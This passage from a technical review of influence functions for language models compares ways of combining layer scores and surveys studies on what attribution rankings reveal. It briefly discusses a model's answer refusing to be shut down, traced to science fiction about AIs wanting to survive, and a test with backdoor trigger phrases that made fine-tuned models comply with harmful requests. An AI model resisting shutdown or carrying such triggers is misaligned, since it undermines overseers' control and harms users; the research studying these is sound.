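Because the groups agree only weakly, the choice of depth can change which examples a researcher finds. Two sets of scores that are mostly noise would also have a low correlation, so the weak agreement doesn't show that every group's scores are informative. For mislabelled examples, the filtering results suggest that some are, since several groups beat random removal on Mistral. Those groups probably detect partly different sets of bad labels, which is a reason to combine them.

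### Averaging, ranking and voting

The usual way to combine the layers' scores is to add or average them, which follows from the influence formula. But one layer with large scores can hide the information in the other layers' scores. In this made-up case, example A is mislabelled and should have the lowest score.

| Example | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Total score | Sum of ranks | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
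| A | −3 | −2 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 2 | −10 | −7 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 20 | 23 | 9 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 10 | 1 |

A has the lowest score in layers 1 and 2, but layer 3's scores are much larger, so B has the lowest total and the filter removes the wrong example. Ranking replaces each layer's scores with positions, from 1 for the lowest to 4 for the highest, and adds them up, which gives A the lowest total. In voting, an example gets $k$ votes from each layer where it scores lowest, $k-1$ where it scores second lowest, and so on down to zero. With $k=2$, A gets the most votes and the filter removes it first.

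Ranking and voting can also give different results. Suppose that, among 100 examples, A is lowest in two layers and highest in the third, while B is 20th from the bottom in all three. Their ranks add up to 102 and 60, so ranking removes B first. Voting with $k=10$ removes A first, because A gets 20 votes from the first two layers and loses none for its high position in the third, while B gets no votes. Which result is better depends on whether A's position is correct in the first two layers or in the third.

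In the versions that Vitel and Chhabra tested, each validation example produces a separate ranking or vote at each layer, and validation examples that the model gets wrong are excluded. The main experiments used $k=30$, so each vote covered fewer than 1% of the training examples.

The table gives win rates on Mistral, this time against every other combination of method, layers and way of combining scores. Random removal had a win rate of 0.43.

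| Layers | DataInf, averaged | DataInf, voting | Dot product, averaged | Dot product, voting | Cosine, averaged | Cosine, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | not run | not run | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 0–7 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| 8–15 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| 16–23 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 24–31 | 0.31 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
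| Classification head | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| All | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

For the dot product, averaging over all layers worked no better than using the head alone. The two accuracies differed by at most about one percentage point on each of the eight tasks. The head's gradients probably dominated the total, as layer 3 does in the example. Replacing averaging with voting raised the accuracy from all layers from 72.1% to 84.4% on one inference task and from 73.9% to 90.7% on film-review sentiment.

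Voting also removed most of the differences between depths. The dot product's win rate ranged from 0.27 to 0.59 with averaged scores, but only from 0.73 to 0.83 with voting. Much of the apparent weakness of late layers on Mistral therefore came from how Vitel and Chhabra had combined the scores.

The head improved from 0.27 to 0.75 on its own, so reconciling different layers can't be the whole explanation. Most of that gain must come from treating each validation example separately or from ignoring the ones the model got wrong. Examples that a model gets wrong tend to have large gradients, so a few of them can dominate an average over validation examples. The experiment didn't test these changes one at a time.

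Voting lowered the win rate of cosine similarity on Mistral for every choice of layers except the head. On the sentiment task with layers 8–15, accuracy fell from 88.9% to 76.4%. Cosine similarity already removes differences in gradient length, so voting has less to correct and may mostly discard useful information. A test on Qwen suggests the value of $k$ matters too. The dot product and DataInf caught the most mislabelled examples with $k$ between 10 and 50, while cosine similarity did worst near 50 and improved with larger values.

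The gains were also less reliable on the other models. On RoBERTa and Llama, ranking and voting often lowered accuracy at judging grammaticality and spotting duplicate questions. With DataInf on Llama, ranking did slightly better than voting.

Both schemes discard the size of each score, so they can help decide which examples to delete but no longer estimate how much an example changed the output.

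### Learning a weight for each layer

A weighted sum gives some layers more say without discarding the sizes of their scores. Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, learn one nonnegative weight $w_\ell$ for each group of parameters, such as a layer:

$$\tilde{\mathcal I}(z_m)=\sum_\ell w_\ell\,\mathcal I_\ell(z_m)$$

They treat each layer's score as the true influence multiplied by a sensitivity $\alpha_\ell$, plus independent noise with variance $\sigma_\ell^2$. The best weights are then proportional to $\alpha_\ell/\sigma_\ell^2$. Suppose the true influence has a variance of 1, and two equally sensitive layers have noise variances of 1 and 4. The signal-to-noise ratio is 1 for the first layer alone, 0.8 for the unweighted sum of both layers, and 1.25 when they are weighted 4 to 1. Adding a noisy layer at full weight can therefore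 be worse than leaving it out, but giving it a small weight is better than either.

Nobody knows the true influences, so Li and colleagues choose the weights that maximise the average of the $k$ highest scores relative to the overall size of the scores:

$$\frac{\frac1k\sum_{m\in\text{top }k}\tilde{\mathcal I}(z_m)}{\sqrt{\sum_m\tilde{\mathcal I}(z_m)^2}}$$

The reasoning is that most training examples barely influence a given query, so their scores are mainly noise, while the highest scores contain more signal. The procedure updates the list of top examples as the weights change. Learning the weights usually takes less than a minute once the separate layer scores are available.

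They tested this on GPT-2 small, trained from scratch on about 233,000 Wikipedia sequences. They learned the weights from one set of queries and measured accuracy on another. The tail-patch scores use the 128 top-ranked examples for each query.

| Method | LDS, unweighted | LDS, weighted | Tail-patch, unweighted | Tail-patch, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 0.063 | 0.092 | 4.66% | 5.60% |
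| LoGra | 0.114 | 0.129 | 6.34% | 6.54% |
| TRAK | 0.127 | 0.146 | 7.77% | 7.88% |
| EK-FAC | 0.151 | 0.183 | 5.54% | 6.09% |

All four methods improved on both measures. EK-FAC's improvement suggests that correcting for curvature doesn't by itself give each layer the right weight. However, this version applied EK-FAC to projected gradients. In the *LoRIF* experiments, EK-FAC without projection reached an LDS of 0.394 with the same kind of model and about the same number of training sequences. Avoiding the projection may therefore matter much more than weighting the layers.

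On Llama3-8B-Instruct, weighting raised the dot product's tail-patch score from 0.04% to 0.65% and LoGra's from 1.78% to 1.92%. Li and colleagues didn't train this model and had to assume its training data included the web text they searched.

The method has no direct measure of the training examples' true influence, and the paper acknowledges that the weights inherit some of the biases of the scores they start from. If a few examples wrongly get very high scores, the objective can favour the layers that produced those scores. The choice of $k$ can matter as well. On one set of synthetic images, setting it to 100 lowered the dot product's LDS from 0.093 to 0.062, which is worse than using no weights. The method also assumes that noise is independent across layers, which is doubtful if neighbouring layers agree partly because they make the same errors.

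### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the Hessian. If every gradient in one layer doubled, that layer's contribution to a dot product would quadruple. With EK-FAC as Grosse and colleagues use it, the curvature and the damping would also quadruple, so the layer's score would stay the same. EK-FAC therefore prevents a layer from dominating just because its gradients are large, as a classification head can in a dot product. This correction may partly explain the even spread of influence over the 52-billion-parameter model.

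The studies also trained their models differently. In their main tests, Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned the embeddings, so training examples could influence a prediction by changing the embeddings. Vitel and Chhabra froze the embeddings and trained only the adapters and the head, which ruled out this kind of influence. They used the embedding gradients only to measure how similar two examples were. Their experiment is a fair test of whether those gradients help find bad labels, but it doesn't show how much influence passes through embeddings when the whole model is trained.

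"Middle layers" also refers to different weights in different studies. Grosse and colleagues used only MLP layers, and Vitel and Chhabra used only adapters on attention matrices. Even if both had found the same depth to be best, neither result on its own would show that the pattern holds for the other type of layer.

The choice of task probably matters at least as much. Vitel and Chhabra ran a second experiment on Qwen and Mistral, using training data made up of several kinds of instruction. A good score would rank examples of the same kind as the query highest. The best layers varied but were generally around 20 to 24. In the mislabelling experiment, which used the same Mistral model and the same type of adapter, the best layers were between 0 and 15.

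The task also helps to explain why Hinterleitner and colleagues found middle layers worse than the first and last ones at recognising an original training example. Their test favours a close match to one particular text, while Grosse and colleagues were looking for passages that shared an idea with the query in different words. A layer that responds less to wording would be worse at recognising the original text but better at finding those passages.

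Li and colleagues found a similar split in an image generator, where they learned separate weights for a picture's subject, style and background. Weights learned for the subject raised the share of top-ten results with the right subject from 19% to 51%, but cut the share with the right style from 62% to 31%. For a language model, it is therefore safer to save each layer's score separately and choose weights by testing them on queries like the ones being studied.

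## What influence rankings show about a model's behaviour

Every influence ranking has a top result, even if no single training example had much effect on the output. Before calling the top results the source of an answer, it helps to check how large their scores are and whether adding or removing those examples changes the model.

### One source or many

Grosse and colleagues scored more than five million training sequences with their 52-billion-parameter model and plotted the 500 highest scores for each of eight queries. For most queries, these scores followed a power law, in which very high scores are rare but far more common than in a bell curve. On a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query.

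The top 1% of five million sequences is still 50,000 sequences, so influence is less concentrated than the percentages suggest. The percentages are also crude because they ignore negative scores. If many sequences have small random scores that cancel out, counting only the positive ones inflates the total, so the top sequences' real share may be larger.

The sizes of the scores are more informative. A score of 1 means one more copy of the sequence would multiply the probability of the whole completion by about 2.7. No sequence scored above 1 for any of the eight queries, and scores above 0.1 were rare. One query, the assistant's refusal to be shut down, is 58 words long. If each word carried one nat (the unit of information based on natural logarithms), a sequence with a score of 0.1 would account for less than 0.2% of the answer's information. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the model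 learned these completions from many examples together.

The search covered only a fraction of the training data, and when scores follow a power law, a larger search tends to find much higher ones. The fitted exponent for the shutdown query was 2.28. If this is the exponent of the density, as the paper's remarks about infinite variance imply, searching ten times as much data would typically raise the top score about sixfold.

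A model may have copied a passage even if the top influence score is low. For the opening of *Anna Karenina*, the evidence of copying was the text of the top 100 sequences, which all contained near-identical passages, although the highest score was only 0.009. One more copy of a famous sentence has little effect on the model. The model may also have already given the words a probability close to 1. If that probability was 0.99, no training example could raise the log-probability by more than about 0.01. Apart from famous quotations like this one, Grosse and colleagues found no clear copying in the assistant's answers, even when they used the keyword filter, which favours overlapping wording.

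### Shared words and shared ideas

What the top results have in common with the query depends heavily on the size of the model. These are highly ranked sequences for three of the queries:

| Query | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Word problem about selling clips | Legal argument about clips on a lift | Worked example about average numbers of friends |
| Binary search code with obscure variable names | Text that repeats the letters A, B and C | Binary search written in Java |
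| Joke that Justin Bieber is Canada's prime minister | Post about remixing a Nickelback song | Satire about Brexit on a Scottish island |

The Nickelback post had a score of 2.57, which would multiply the probability of the joke by 13. Most of that influence came from words that also appear in the joke, which calls Nickelback the official government band. A very high score in a small model can therefore reflect little more than a shared unusual name. For simple facts, however, even the small model's top sequences often contained the information needed to complete the sentence.

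Translating a query gives a cleaner test because it removes most of the words the query shares with the training sequences. Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English sequences for two queries and scored them again after translating the queries into Korean and Turkish. The sequences' influence on the translated queries almost disappeared in the smallest model but grew steadily with model size.

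Even the large model's scores depended on word order. Grosse and colleagues invented a fact, that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and wrote possible training sequences that stated it in different ways. Sequences that gave the name after the description had high scores. When the name came first, the score was much lower, and deleting the description didn't change it, so only the name contributed. A passage can therefore state the right fact and still rank low. But they scored these sequences without training on them, and they acknowledge that real training might help a model generalize a fact from one word order to another in ways that influence functions miss.

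For the shutdown query, the small model's top 20 sequences shared short phrases with the answer, such as "continue existing". The large model's top sequences were mostly science fiction in which an AI behaves like a person, often one who wants to survive. One was about a man close to death in a desert. Grosse and colleagues take this as support for imitation at an abstract level, and as weak evidence against the idea that the model was planning. The evidence is weak because a general ability to plan might come from so many examples that none of them would rank highly. They also computed the scores using pretrained models smaller than the assistant that gave the answer, so the results are about how a model could come to produce such an answer, not why the finished assistant gave it.

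### Facts and procedures

Ruis and colleagues used influence rankings to study how models learn to reason. For each of two models, they scored five million pretraining documents against 40 factual questions and 40 short mathematical problems, which involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or a linear equation.

A document's score for one problem usually predicted its score for other problems of the same type with different numbers. Scores for different factual questions were mostly uncorrelated. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models draw on *procedural knowledge* from documents that demonstrate how to do a kind of calculation. The correlation between problems was strongest for slopes. Documents that show how to find a slope, in code or as an equation, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope problems with the 7-billion-parameter model and for all 20 with the 35-billion-parameter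 model.

Ruis and colleagues found the answers to 55% of the factual questions in the top 500 documents for the smaller model, and 30% for the larger one, whose questions were more obscure. For the mathematical problems, they found the answer only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. Relevant documents did exist, since they found reasoning steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems in documents ranked below the top 500.

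Similar wording could explain some of the correlation, because the model writes nearly the same steps for every slope problem and changes only the numbers. To test this, Ruis and colleagues wrote control questions that look like the problems but need no reasoning, such as one that states the slope of a line and then asks for it. These mostly showed no correlation, but the researchers still think formatting accounts for part of the correlation in the original problems.

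The missing answers are harder to interpret. If thousands of documents contain "7 − 4 = 3", each one has little influence, whether the model retrieves the result or computes it. The sample could also have missed rare but highly influential documents, though Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely. The correlations and the slope documents are therefore better evidence for procedural knowledge than the absence of answers.

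Code was overrepresented at both ends of the rankings for mathematical problems. Pages from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, appeared near the top about ten times as often as expected by chance, and the pattern at the bottom was similar. Code therefore seems to affect these answers strongly, but adding more of it may not always help.

These results rest on many approximations. Most are also in Grosse and colleagues' work: a linear estimate, independent layers, MLP parameters only and compressed query gradients. Ruis and colleagues also split each covariance matrix, into two blocks for the smaller model and four for the larger. The answers come from fine-tuned models, but Ruis and colleagues take the curvature and document gradients from the base models and replace the curvature of the fine-tuning loss with the identity matrix. On a 124-million-parameter model, scores computed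 with compressed query gradients and four blocks had a correlation of 0.93 with scores from ordinary EK-FAC. This suggests that those two approximations change the scores little, but it doesn't test most of the others, because ordinary EK-FAC makes them too.

### Removing and adding examples

To test whether high scores correspond to real effects, Ruis and colleagues removed the top-ranked examples from several fine-tuning sets and trained again. They compared EK-FAC with the gradient dot product and random removal. Each figure below is an average over five runs. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts text, so removing useful examples should raise it and lower accuracy.

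| Test | Examples removed | Random | Dot product | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text, GPT-2, perplexity | 300 of 4,656 | 22.15 | 22.45 | 23.05 |
| Reading comprehension, 7B model, accuracy | 2,000 of 8,000 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Multiple-choice reading, 7B model, accuracy | 2,500 of 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

EK-FAC had the largest effect in all three rows. The accuracy results varied a lot between runs, and the dot product did about as well as EK-FAC when 1,000 reading comprehension examples were removed. But the difference from random removal is large enough to show that influence on log-probability can carry over to accuracy, which the formula doesn't guarantee.

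The check doesn't test the main finding. Ruis and colleagues removed fine-tuning examples, not pretraining documents, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would get worse at slope problems without the documents about slopes. They say that repeating it on even part of the pretraining data would be extremely expensive.

Chen and colleagues changed the pretraining data of Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. They scored every training example from the period when induction heads and previous-token heads form. Then they repeated that part of training, either ignoring the gradients of the highest-scoring examples or adding a second copy of each. They changed at most 10% of the examples and kept the original data order, settings and random seeds.

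Removing the high-scoring examples delayed or weakened the induction heads, and duplicating those examples made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating the same number of random examples had little effect. The high-scoring examples for one induction head also affected other induction heads, but overlapped much less with the high-scoring examples for other kinds of heads. This makes it unlikely that the method simply found examples with unusually large gradients.

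Many of the top examples were highly repetitive, including XML, LaTeX and strings of meaningless characters. This makes sense because induction heads work by copying. Chen and colleagues had a language model describe the patterns and write programs to generate similar text. Adding this synthetic text raised the induction score by 10% to 16% in the four models. Repetition therefore seems to account for much of the top examples' effect, and a random control can't show how much better the influence score is than a simple search for repetitive text.

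The high-scoring examples affected how quickly the heads formed, but the models didn't need them to form the heads, which limits the sense in which these examples can be called a "source". The heads eventually reached similar strengths with or without them, and still developed to some extent when Chen and colleagues ignored 95% of the examples in the period.

Grosse and colleagues expected influence functions to miss the formation of circuits. These results suggest they were too pessimistic, at least about finding data that speeds up the formation of an attention head.

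The models' ability to use earlier text in a long passage rose and fell with the strength of the induction heads. Chen and colleagues call this causal evidence that the heads produce the ability. However, they changed the heads only indirectly, by changing the data, and they acknowledge that repetitive text could improve the use of context in another way.

### The case against influence functions

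The most sceptical results come from Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (a different team from the one that learned weights for layers). They fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B with LoRA adapters on query and value matrices, then tested whether influence scores could find training examples of a known kind:

- In the harmful-data test, the query was a harmful answer, and the researchers looked for harmful examples among harmless ones.
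- In the class test, they looked for examples with the same emotion, sentence transformation or type of arithmetic problem as the query.
- In the backdoor test, certain phrases made the model comply with harmful requests, and they looked for examples with the same trigger phrase.

The table compares the gradient dot product, LiSSA and DataInf with *representation similarity*, which ignores gradients and compares the final layer's activations at the last token. It shows how often each method's top-ranked example was of the right kind in the hardest version of each test. The chance level for backdoors assumes six groups of equal size, one for each of the five triggers and one for requests without a trigger.

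| Test | Model | Chance | Dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful data, 20 of 250 examples | Llama | 8% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |
| | Mistral | 8% | 21.2% | 21.2% | 10.0% | 96.0% |
| Five emotions | Llama | 20% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 33.2% | 88.5% |
| | Mistral | 20% | 43.8% | 43.7% | 35.5% | 92.2% |
| Ten sentence transformations | Llama | 10% | 14.0% | 15.0% | 39.0% | 100% |
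| | Mistral | 10% | 54.0% | 54.1% | 32.0% | 100% |
| Ten types of arithmetic problem | Llama | 10% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 100% |
| | Mistral | 10% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 96.0% | 100% |
| Five backdoor triggers | Llama | 17% | 42.6% | 42.6% | 26.0% | 100% |
| | Mistral | 17% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.3% | 95.7% |

Representation similarity did better than the influence methods in every row, but it still did poorly at finding all the harmful examples. On Mistral, its top 20 results contained only about three of the 20 harmful examples, compared with about two for the influence methods.

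These tests favour methods that measure similarity, because the right answer is always an example of the same kind as the query. But the methods that failed on harmful data still missed examples that caused the behaviour. The success rate of harmful requests was 0.48% after Llama was fine-tuned on harmless examples alone, and 90.48% after it was fine-tuned on the mixed data. Li and colleagues also trained new models on the examples each method selected, and those chosen by representation similarity produced better models for emotions and sentence transformations.

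The dot product's 0.1% on Llama is far below chance, so random errors alone would not explain it. A few harmless examples seem to have ranked first for almost every query, perhaps because their gradients were large.

One of the three explanations Li and colleagues give is error in approximating the inverse Hessian. They argue that if the Hessian has low rank, the damped inverse is close to a multiple of the identity, so Hessian-aware scores are close to dot products. The argument resembles the one in *An Isotropic Approach* and has the same weakness, that a few steep directions can still determine the ranking. They illustrate it with simulated matrices instead of measuring a language model's Hessian.

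The study ran LiSSA for only ten steps, which may be a simpler explanation for why LiSSA and the dot product gave almost identical results. According to the rule from Wang and colleagues, stopping that early adds damping of more than a tenth of the largest curvature, if the step size is small enough for LiSSA to converge. DataInf can also lose most of its curvature correction when gradients point in many directions.

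They also blame uncertain convergence. The influence methods' accuracy rose and fell between checkpoints during fine-tuning, while representation similarity stayed accurate. This is a practical problem because a user has to pick a checkpoint, but it doesn't invalidate the formula, since the PBRF gives the score a meaning wherever training stops.

The explanation they consider most fundamental is that changes in parameters don't match changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama on harmless data and on harmful data moved the parameters by about the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data made the model comply with harmful requests. This is the least convincing of the three explanations, because an influence score multiplies the parameters' movement by the query's gradient, so two changes of equal length can have completely different scores. It is fair to object more narrowly that a score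 for the log-probability of one answer need not predict how often a model complies across hundreds of requests.

Another possible reply is that Li and colleagues combined the gradients from all the adapted layers into one score, which a few layers can dominate. Vitel and Chhabra's voting scheme might help, but it had mixed results on mislabelled data, so it would need testing on these tasks.

The results of Li and colleagues are a strong reason not to rely on dot products, DataInf or a short run of LiSSA to find harmful examples in a small fine-tuning set. They are much weaker evidence about the rankings that Grosse and colleagues or Ruis and colleagues produced, because Li and colleagues didn't test EK-FAC or study pretraining data.

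### How much accuracy each use needs

Finding relevant examples needs the least accuracy. A researcher who plans to read 100 results can tolerate many irrelevant ones, as long as the list includes some useful texts. Keyword search and representation similarity take far less computation than influence functions and often do better at this task. Influence functions are most useful when the relevant text shares few words with the query, as in the desert story. Grosse and colleagues asked crowdworkers to explain how top-ranked sequences related to the queries, and the workers found most of them relevant. But judging relevance by eye is risky, because people can often find a connection between two passages when asked to look for one.

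Ranking is more demanding, because a claim that one text mattered more than another depends on their order being right. Comparisons that average over many documents and queries, like those between facts and procedures, can be reliable despite a lot of random error in the scores, but the same error could change which document ranks first. For one of Ruis and colleagues' reasoning problems, where the scores were especially concentrated, the top document was unrelated to the question. To reduce noise, they divided each score by the document's gradient norm before reading the top results, so the order partly depends on that choice.

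Predicting the effect of removal is harder still, because the scores must have the right sizes as well as the right order. Even scores that are exact for single examples can be wrong about the effect of removing a group. Suppose a model gives a fact a probability of $n/(n+1)$ after seeing $n$ copies of it. With 100 copies, removing one lowers the log-probability by about 0.0001, so the summed scores for 99 copies predict a fall of about 0.01. Removing those 99 actually lowers it by 0.68, because the probability drops from 0.99 to 0.5.

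The removal experiments here show that removing high-scoring groups has a larger effect than removing random ones, but they don't test whether the scores predict the size of that effect. The LDS comes closer, but it uses random subsets and checks only whether the scores put them in the right order. When a decision depends on the size of the effect, such as whether deleting certain documents would remove a dangerous ability, the scores can help researchers choose what to delete, but they still have to retrain the model and measure the result.
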